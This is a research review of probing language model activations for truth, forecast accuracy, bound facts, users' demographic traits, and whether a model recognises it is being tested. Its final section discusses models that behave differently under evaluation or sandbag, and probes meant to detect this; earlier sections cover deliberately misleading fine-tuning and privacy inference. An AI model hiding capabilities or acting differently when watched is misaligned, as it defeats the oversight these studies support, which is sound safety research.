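Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without telling the probe which statements are true. This matters for questions that people can't answer themselves. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two opposite statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". It first subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes". It then looks for a probe p that minimises

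[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

over all pairs. The first term is the consistency condition, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its opposite to add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe's accuracy was on average 4 percentage points higher than that of the models' own answers.

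Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, pointed out that truth is only one of many properties that satisfy these conditions. Let h be any yes-or-no property of the question, coded as 1 and 0. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of zero. They confirmed the problem by adding one of two irrelevant words at random to film reviews. The search often found which word had been added rather than whether the review was positive. When they added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, it often found Alice's opinion.

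Labels remove much of this ambiguity, since a property that disagrees with them raises the loss. But using them gives up the original aim of finding answers that nobody can label, and they can't distinguish truth from a property that agrees with it on all the labelled statements.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the unsupervised method and an earlier supervised one on statements containing "not". Probes that were accurate on plain statements failed on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that the probes had learned something that accompanies truth in the training data, and that even a probe that succeeded on negated statements might be detecting another such property instead of truth.

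Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that truth takes up two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, and leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation is

h = τg + τs·q,

where g is a general truth direction and q is one that reverses under negation. A probe trained only on plain statements learns g + q. On negated statements, its score is

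τ(g + q)·(g − q) = τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²).

The probe works if g is longer than q. If they have the same length, its score is uninformative, and if q is longer, it gets every negated statement wrong.

Bürger and colleagues therefore trained their probe on plain and negated statements together, which separates g from q. Their main analysis used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, the probe was 94% accurate on simple statements. They also tested it on 52 scenarios in which the model itself had lied. The summary reports 95% accuracy on these, against 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search, but the conference abstract reports 82% for the probe.

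Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the negation test in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that in almost every pair it ranked the false statement above the true one. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers the general direction dominated, and the plain-statement probe also worked on negated statements. The two-direction structure found at layer 12 therefore describes a transitional stage rather than the whole network. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated statements were first opposite, then perpendicular,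 and finally aligned.

For simple facts, these results answer the objection about negation, but they don't show that g represents truth itself. Bürger and colleagues concede that g could be a combination of narrower features, any of which might fail on new kinds of text.

### What wording alone can predict

Garg trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. On most of the datasets, their accuracy was close to the 0.5 expected by chance, with 0.46 for cities, 0.53 for companies and 0.65 for translations of Spanish words. But they reached 0.99 on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and 0.97 on the "smaller than" version. A classifier can do this by learning that a "larger than" statement is usually true if "ninety" comes before the phrase and usually false if it comes after. A high probe score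 within these two datasets is therefore almost no evidence of a truth direction.

Transfer between datasets is a much stricter test. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on the rest. For four of these transfers, Garg compared the accuracy of their difference-of-means probes with that of a wording classifier trained on the same data:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
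|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, number words don't help to judge whether "nariz" means "giraffe", so the model must compute something that distinguishes true statements from false ones in both datasets. The probes achieve 94% of the possible improvement over a baseline that uses only the wording.

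The shared property could still be plausibility, since truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the translations. The second row is better evidence on this point because the correlation is −0.89 on negated translations, so a probe that detected plausible text would do far worse than chance there.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether probes for plausibility could tell true statements from false ones. They trained probes on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. These probes did well on the plain translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

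In the last two rows, the training data contain only one side of a contrast. The wording classifier and some of the probes learn cues that predict the wrong label in the new data. Marks and Tegmark argue that larger models represent truth more abstractly. The scores on number statements support this, rising from 0.07 in the smaller model to 0.55 in the larger one, but on negated statements about cities the larger model's probe does worse. Training on statements together with their opposites works better in both models.

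### Whether the model uses the direction

Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along the probe directions while the model judged whether statements about translations were true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In Llama-2-13B, the difference-of-means probe trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for the reverse. A logistic regression probe trained on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes were about equally accurate.

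The model uses information along this direction, but the test can't show that this information is truth. The direction from the plausibility data scored 0.70 and 0.54. All the test statements were plain translations, for which plausibility and truth nearly coincide. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would separate the two, because raising plausibility should then make the model's judgement worse.

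### Depth and difficulty

Researchers have mostly decoded whether simple factual statements are true from layers about 40% of the way through the network. Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of 40 in Llama-2-13B, and Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of 32. Results from Llama-3.1-8B suggest looking somewhat later for a direction that also works on negated statements, and later still for statements that require calculation.

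Poulis and colleagues compared statements that take different numbers of steps to verify. Probes for the truth of single facts, their negations and pairs of facts were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers on. For one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the AUC was only about 0.65 at layer 12 and rose in later layers. The truth of statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, also became decodable late, and the AUC reached only 0.82 at layer 25.

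Probes trained on simpler statements transferred poorly to harder ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, and one trained on two-step sums stayed below 0.65 on three-step sums. For lists of two, the model can compare each city with the country directly, without keeping a count. The probes' performance began to fall at lists of three.

These failures may occur because the model represents the truth of a count in a different direction from the truth of a simple fact, or because it often fails to work out the count. For five cities, the AUC of 0.82 shows that the activations contain much of the answer, which favours the first explanation. For three-step sums, the second is just as likely, because Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers. Harder statements are also longer, which could contribute to the failures.

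The prompt changes the direction too. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple fact, the probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes also transferred better with such questions. Those trained on two-step sums reached an AUC of 0.96 on simple facts, but generalised only weakly without a question. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that adding context to a statement also rotates its truth direction. The directions with and without context were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones.

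### One direction or many

Other results from 2024 and 2025 conflict on how well truth probes generalise. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a probe trained on more than 40 datasets generalised well, while probes trained on a single dataset did not. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports good generalisation across logical forms, but weaker generalisation on harder question-answering data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian and colleagues, 2025) found that the directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, and that combining several probes did not help.

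Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence of separate representations than they seem. Suppose an activation has a first entry with variance 1 and a second with variance 0.0001. Probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine similarity of −0.98, so they point in almost opposite directions. Yet their predictions are nearly identical, because the second entry hardly varies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore compare two probes A and B by

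wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. In the example this gives 0.98. Across their datasets it predicted how well a probe transfers with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The probes didn't work on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of only about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted its true statements as lies because those statements broke the instruction.

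The second failure is weak evidence against a general truth direction. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would get every one of those labels wrong, because the labels describe whether the model does what the user expects. The first failure is a more serious problem for lie detection, though it was less severe before the models were trained as chat assistants. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on this kind of lying, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

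A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist alongside specialised ones and that training on a single dataset usually finds a mixture of the two. But a probe that also classifies the inverted labels correctly can't be detecting only whether a statement is true. It may combine several features that together sort the training examples correctly, which would explain why it can still fail on new kinds of deception.

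To find the specialised directions, Ying and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe to all the kinds of truth together and erased its direction, then removed directions shared by only some kinds. Finally, they fitted a new probe for each kind to what was left of the activations. Each probe was accurate on its own kind and close to chance on the others. Some of these directions may encode a quirk of the dataset instead of a kind of truth, because a language model wrote most of the statements and Ying and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the statements could be classified from their wording alone.

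In a steering test on Llama-3.1-8B, the specialised directions raised the log odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 1.05.

A general truth direction may arise in training because tracking whether the text so far is accurate helps a model predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones, and the model developed a linear truth direction. In ordinary text, this mechanism could equally produce a feature for whether the source is usually accurate.

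The evidence supports a shared direction in the middle and later layers that separates true from false short statements of fact, and that neither wording nor plausibility alone can explain. But this direction changes with the prompt, fails on counting and longer sums, and misses some lies entirely, so the evidence doesn't support a universal one.

### Forecasts

All the statements so far were already true or false when the model read them. For a question about the future, neither the prompt nor the weights contain the outcome, so a probe can at most read how likely that outcome is. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to forecast events. The model receives an open-ended question with related news articles, reasons in writing, and gives a short answer with a probability that it is right.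 The probe was trained to predict whether the answer would turn out to be correct.

The relevant information may be spread over hundreds of tokens of reasoning, so the probes pool the activations x₁ to x_N instead of reading a single one. Sarfati and colleagues compared three ways of doing so:

| Pooling | What the probe receives |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/N) Σ xᵢ |
| Attention | Σ aᵢxᵢ, where the weights aᵢ = softmax(xᵢ·q) depend on a trained vector q |
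| Covariance | (1/N) Σ (Lᵀxᵢ)(Rᵀxᵢ)ᵀ, where L and R are trained matrices that shorten each activation |

Covariance pooling detects which entries of the activation vectors rise and fall together across tokens. For example, the two-token sequence (1, 1), (−1, −1) and the sequence (1, −1), (−1, 1) both have a mean of zero, but the average product of the two entries is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

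A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts forecasts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin / all forecasts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

The Eternis model was overconfident. Answers to which it gave a probability of about 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues also tested two GLM models that had no forecasting training as part of the study:

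| Model | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, probe | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the Eternis model, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its probabilities were better calibrated. That improvement doesn't require any hidden knowledge, because the probe learned from its training labels how often such forecasts come true. The same labels could be used to rescale the stated confidence without changing its AUC. When Sarfati and colleagues rescaled stated confidence on mathematics problems, one model's ended up slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an error of 0.125 against 0.143.

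For GLM-4.5-Air, by contrast, the probe's AUC was still 0.11 higher than that of the model's stated confidence (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.15) after excluding cases in which the reasoning had already given a probability. Its activations were therefore a better basis for predicting which forecasts would come true than its stated confidence. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the gain was 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero.

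The probes may partly be detecting whether the articles nearly settle the question. The Eternis model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting which articles do. A baseline computed from the prompt would show how much of the AUC this explains.

Most of the signal is present before the model starts to reason. Probes at the end of the prompt had an AUC of about 0.76. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the test questions. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's likely candidates. The activations could therefore help estimate whether a forecast is right,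 but there is little evidence that they contained a better answer than the one the model gave.

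## Who a text describes and who is writing it

A truth probe classifies a given statement as true or false. Decoding the statement itself from a model's activations, such as that Greg is a nurse, is harder. When the prompt states such facts, the hard part is matching each one to the right person. Other facts about people, such as the user's age, are only implied, and a probe for them may detect little more than the user's choice of words.

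### From words to propositions

One could train a separate probe for every possible fact. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes early work of this kind, which used probes to determine whether, say, a chest in a small text world contained a key. According to the paper, this method cannot find a proposition that nobody anticipated. The number of probes also grows quickly, since pairing 50 names with 50 occupations gives 2,500 possible facts.

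Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build each fact from its parts, such as a name and an occupation. For 50 names and 50 occupations, their method needs only 100 directions and a rule for matching names to occupations. They applied it to Tulu-2-13B, a chat version of Llama 2.

For a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the first step uses one probe for names and another for occupations. Each probe has one direction per value. That direction is the average activation for the value minus the average over all values, which extends the difference of means to more than two classes. At every token, the probe outputs the value whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or "none" if no dot product exceeds a threshold. The occupation probe should output "nurse" and "physicist"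 at those two words and "none" everywhere else.

The second step works out who has which occupation. Feng and Steinhardt had found in 2023 that a token's activation contains a binding component as well as its content, and that this component is similar for tokens that belong together. The similarity of two activations z₁ and z₂ is

d(z₁, z₂) = z₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ z₂,

where U holds 50 binding directions and S their strengths. In a toy version with a single direction of strength 1, the similarity is just the product of two numbers:

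| | Greg (1.0) | Laura (−0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| nurse (0.8) | 0.80 | −0.72 |
| physicist (−1.1) | −1.10 | 0.99 |

The algorithm gives each occupation to the name with the highest similarity, so Greg is the nurse and Laura the physicist.

Feng and colleagues found the binding directions by calculating how small joint changes to a name and an attribute affect the model's own matching of the two, rather than by fitting a probe to labels. They kept the 50 strongest of 5,120 directions and tested them on texts about three people in three countries. Swapping two people's components along these directions made the model swap their countries in its answers. Swapping along random directions did not do this without also changing the content. The model therefore uses this part of the activation to keep track of which attribute belongs to which person.

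### Stories, translations and manipulated answers

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple templates about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so each text contained six facts. For the test, GPT-3.5 rewrote the facts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. For comparison, the researchers also asked the probed model about the facts directly. They measured how often all six facts were right and how much the decoded and true sets of facts overlapped (the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one).

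| Text | All six right, probes | All six right, model's answers | Overlap, probes | Overlap, model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 24% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
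| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Replacing the binding directions with random ones lowered the overlap on the templates from 0.99 to 0.33. Finding every attribute but assigning them all to the same person gives the same 0.33, because three facts are then right, three are wrong and three true ones are missing, for an overlap of 3/9. The remaining 0.66 comes from binding, which assigns each attribute to the right person.

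Most of the errors in Spanish seem to arise in the first step. The food probe found exactly the right foods in 58% of the Spanish stories, and the occupation probe found the right occupations in 74%. If the four probes made their errors independently, all four would be right in about 35% of the stories, not far above the 26% the full method reached.

The similarity measure also has known faults. It partly reflects the order in which names and attributes appear, and in a text about three people it did not clearly separate the second person from the third. Feng and colleagues tested a sentence saying that Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively, and the tokens still grouped by person. This rules out sentence boundaries as the explanation for the grouping but not order, because the first name still goes with the first country.

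The last four rows of the table are for manipulated models. In three, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." In the fourth, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as an attacker might do to plant a hidden fault. The instruction made most of the model's answers useless but hardly affected the probes. The fine-tuning reduced the share of texts the probes got fully right from 26% to 9%, but the probes still recovered far more than the model's answers did.

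Part of this robustness is unsurprising, because the word "nurse" is in the prompt whatever the instruction says. A probe that detects the word may reveal nothing about the model's beliefs. The binding results are more informative because they indicate that the model still identifies the nurse correctly and goes wrong only later, when it answers.

A third test concerned gender bias. The model may answer that the CEO is male even when the text makes clear that the CEO is the woman who lives in Canada. The paper's abstract describes the decoded facts as faithful here too, but the binding measure was also more accurate when the genders matched the stereotype. The gap was much smaller than for the model's answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias enters both when the model assigns genders to people and when it answers questions about them.

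### A dashboard of the user

A chatbot's activations can reflect facts about the user that nobody has stated. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, and showed users the estimates on a dashboard beside the conversation. Users could also change an estimate and see how the chatbot's answers changed.

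Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on conversations in which an attribute of the user was known. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute by role-playing users with that attribute. A reading probe takes the activation after an added prompt that asks the model about the user. A control probe takes the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies, and Chen and colleagues used its direction to steer the model.

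Garg computed a floor for both with classifiers that used only the wording of the same conversations:

| Attribute | Most common class | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and every control probe scores below it. The classifier scores almost the same when given only the user's messages (0.91 to 0.98), so the cues are also in what the role-played user writes, not only in the chatbot's replies.

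Some of the cues might be habits of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the wording classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy was 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. A classifier both trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 0.93, 0.97 and 0.77. Writing habits could therefore explain a gap of 5 points for age and 7 for socioeconomic status. Accuracy for gender was low in both tests, probably because Llama-2-Chat's conversations reveal gender less and not because of writing habits.

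Llama-2-Chat could still have a model of its user despite the floor. Suppose one chatbot infers the user's age from everything it reads, and another only retains which words occurred. In conversations written to reveal the user's age, probes on both would score about 0.98. The headroom is too small for any probe's accuracy to show which kind of chatbot Llama-2-Chat is.

### Traits of the user or traits of the words

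Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, raised the same problem in a talk. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe outputs "wealthy". It may be responding to the user's wealth or only to a word associated with wealth.

Binding matters here too, because a user who mentions a neighbour's Rolls-Royce should not be classified as rich on that basis. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses training data with 2,500 synthetic messages that state the user's gender, race and class but also mention someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour. Another 500 messages reveal nothing about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) similarly gives its probes a "no information" class so that they don't have to assign every user to a group.

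In the three larger of the four models that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested, the probes had an AUC above 0.98. A classifier based only on wording could probably match this, since "I'm poor" is easy to distinguish from "my neighbor is poor". They also applied the same probes to messages in which the user gave only a name, where word sequences learned from explicit statements such as "I'm a woman" would not help. In Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.989 for the gender usually associated with the first name and 0.984 for the race most associated with the surname.

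The probes gave similar results for occupations. Their gender estimates in the three larger models had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 with the actual share of women in each job, and their class estimates had correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 with wages. In OLMo, whose training texts are public, the gender estimates also had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of women that those texts associate with each job.

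The models thus connect names and jobs with gender, but static word embeddings do too. These tests show that the probes detect more than explicit statements, but not that the model attributes the trait to the user. One could test this by giving the name or job to the user's neighbour and checking whether the estimate for the user stays the same.

Interventions on the activations provide separate evidence, because the text stays the same and so its wording cannot explain why the answers change. In the dashboard study, pushing Llama-2-Chat's activations along a control probe's direction shifted its answers towards ones suited to the chosen kind of user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked models to guess where a user's parents came from. Pushing the activations along the race direction moved the guesses from Nigeria towards France, and reversing the push moved them the other way. Pushing along the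 gender direction changed the first names the models guessed for the user.

These directions therefore affect the output, but a direction that merely makes feminine words more likely would also produce feminine names. A researcher could test whether a direction represents the user by steering the model along it and then asking about both the user and a neighbour. If it does, only the answers about the user should change, just as swapping the binding directions changed the model's answers about who lived where.

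### Real users

Conversations between real people and chatbots reveal much less about the user than role-played ones. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own attributes. One has 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 with people in India and the United States. They trained linear probes on the last token's activation at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

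They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a group's members that the probe finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. The macro version gives every group equal weight, so a probe that always guesses the largest group scores badly. The best probes reached about 0.4 when choosing among all groups, and about 0.7 when choosing between two groups of equal size, where random guessing gives about 0.5. Many of these pairs were extremes, such as users aged 18 to 24 against those over 55, which makes the task easier. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to decode.

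Most probes beat both random guessing and always predicting the majority class in some later layers. But Neplenbroek and colleagues did not compare them with a classifier trained on the text, and younger users in one of the collections asked about job hunting more often. A probe that detected only the topic could therefore beat both baselines on age.

The low scores also don't prove that the models lack the information. The dashboard's reading probes were helped by a prompt that asked about the user, and models may not store such facts at the last token of an ordinary conversation. However, when asked directly, even Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always guessing the most common class on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency, and it never guessed that a user was over 55.

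Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether these attributes affect advice by appending questions to the conversations, such as what salary to ask for in a new job. Where groups differed significantly, the recommendations for the two most distinct groups differed by $342 on average. Between individual conversations, the difference could reach $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's attributes did. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talking about a job search lowered it.

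A group can receive different advice even if the model has not inferred who belongs to it. For example, if young people discuss job searches more often, and those conversations lower the recommended salary, young people will get lower recommendations on average. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics reduced the differences only for political questions.

### Privacy

The weak probes on single conversations are little protection for someone whose whole chat history is available. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B users' message histories after removing everything they had explicitly disclosed about themselves. The model inferred three attributes from the text, without any probe. The scores are F1 averaged by group size:

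| Attribute | Most common class | Classifier on text features | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The language model adds a great deal to a simpler classifier for predicting country, but almost nothing for predicting age. On average, its gender prediction settled on the right answer after 21% of the history for men and 37% for women. Some of that gap could come from a default guess of "male", which is right from the start for men.

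Deleting names, ages and addresses from chat logs does not make them anonymous, and an attacker who has the text does not need the activations. Storing activations instead of text would not help, because anyone who has the activations for every token and the model's weights can reconstruct the prompt.

A company that runs a chatbot could use probes to estimate users' traits without telling them, even if the chatbot refuses to discuss those traits. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's tests, for example, GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". At the accuracy Neplenbroek and colleagues found, the estimates would often be wrong in a user's first conversation. A service that relied on them would treat many people according to traits they don't have. A dashboard showing the estimates would at least let those people notice the errors.

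## Whether the model is being tested

Developers test language models before release, for example to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Test results are a reliable guide to the model's behavior with real users only if it doesn't act differently when tested. A model that distinguishes tests from ordinary use might refuse harmful requests only during tests, or hide a dangerous skill by giving wrong answers on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

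Researchers usually check whether a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking the model also has a drawback, because the question itself suggests a test. A probe avoids both problems by reading the activations while the model processes the prompt.

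### The first probes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote yes-or-no questions about whether the model was being tested and appended each answer in turn. The difference between the two answers' mean activations at the answer token gave them the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

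Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. The probe had an AUC of 0.816 at the best layer, though they chose that layer using the same prompts. Classifying the prompts by length alone gave an AUC of 0.584, by number of special characters 0.598, and by a random direction in the activations 0.517. They concluded that the probe had found meaningful features and not just spurious correlations.

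A richer baseline undermines that conclusion. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts from the same 400 prompts, and it reached an AUC of 0.993 on prompts it had not seen. The tests are multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, and the rest are real user requests, so the word "choice" indicates a test and "write" or "message" indicates ordinary use. The comparison favours the word classifier, which learned from this dataset's labels, whereas the probe's direction came from other data. Even so, no probe could beat the word classifier's AUC by as much as 0.01, and any direction that responds to multiple-choice questions will score well on this dataset.

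The same doubt applies to Nguyen and colleagues' results from running the probe on existing deception tests. The probe labelled all the prompts in an insider-trading set as tests, along with 94% of those in a sandbagging set, 81% in a role-playing set, and 37% in a set of short, realistic scenarios. The researchers suggest that the model already represents such tests as artificial. But they also noticed that prompts labelled as tests often had more formatting, and that the probe misclassified users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

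Steering the activations along the probe's direction gave no evidence that the model uses that direction. Instructions to sandbag cut Llama's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the loss, while a sentence in the prompt about being deployed recovered 83%. However, the model had been told to sandbag, so it could do so without detecting whether it was being tested.

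### Does the signal grow with model size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the signal grows with model size according to a power law, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the signal by the same factor. If so, researchers could forecast the signal for models that don't exist yet. They left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, because they were concerned that the training data for these models included benchmark data.

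*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used more sizes per family and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the best layer's AUC fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.66 at 9 billion and 0.59 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.79 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion.

Whether a probe's score rises or falls with model size can depend on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël wrote six ways of presenting the same tasks as a test and six ways of presenting them as ordinary use, then paired them to build 36 probes for each of four Qwen 2.5 models. The score rose with model size for 21 of the pairs and fell for 15, with correlations ranging from −0.99 to 0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for each pair was largely the same on separate halves of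 the test prompts, and both rising and falling trends also appeared in two other model families.

The scoring method also inflates the numbers. Chaudhary and colleagues score a model by |AUC − 0.5| at its best layer, so an AUC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7, and even a meaningless direction scores above zero at some layer. To measure this effect, Noël randomly swapped the labels "test" and "ordinary use" within the pairs of prompts that define the direction. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores for the four models Noël checked. Correcting for the choice of best layer only reduced the correlation behind the upward trend across the 15 models from 0.60 to 0.56. But that correction doesn't address the choice of wording or the cues in the test prompts, so the trend is weak evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests.

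### Separating the setting from the format

Benchmark questions usually differ from user messages in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User messages that DeepSeek-V3, a language model, rewrote as benchmark questions |
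| Conversational format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations | User messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The standard probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova trained it as earlier studies had done, on benchmark questions against user messages, with 1,076 of each and matched lengths. A second probe was trained on all four cells. At layer 24, the probes labelled these percentages of prompts as tests:

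| | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | User messages | Rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels by format alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Standard probe | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Probe trained on all four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

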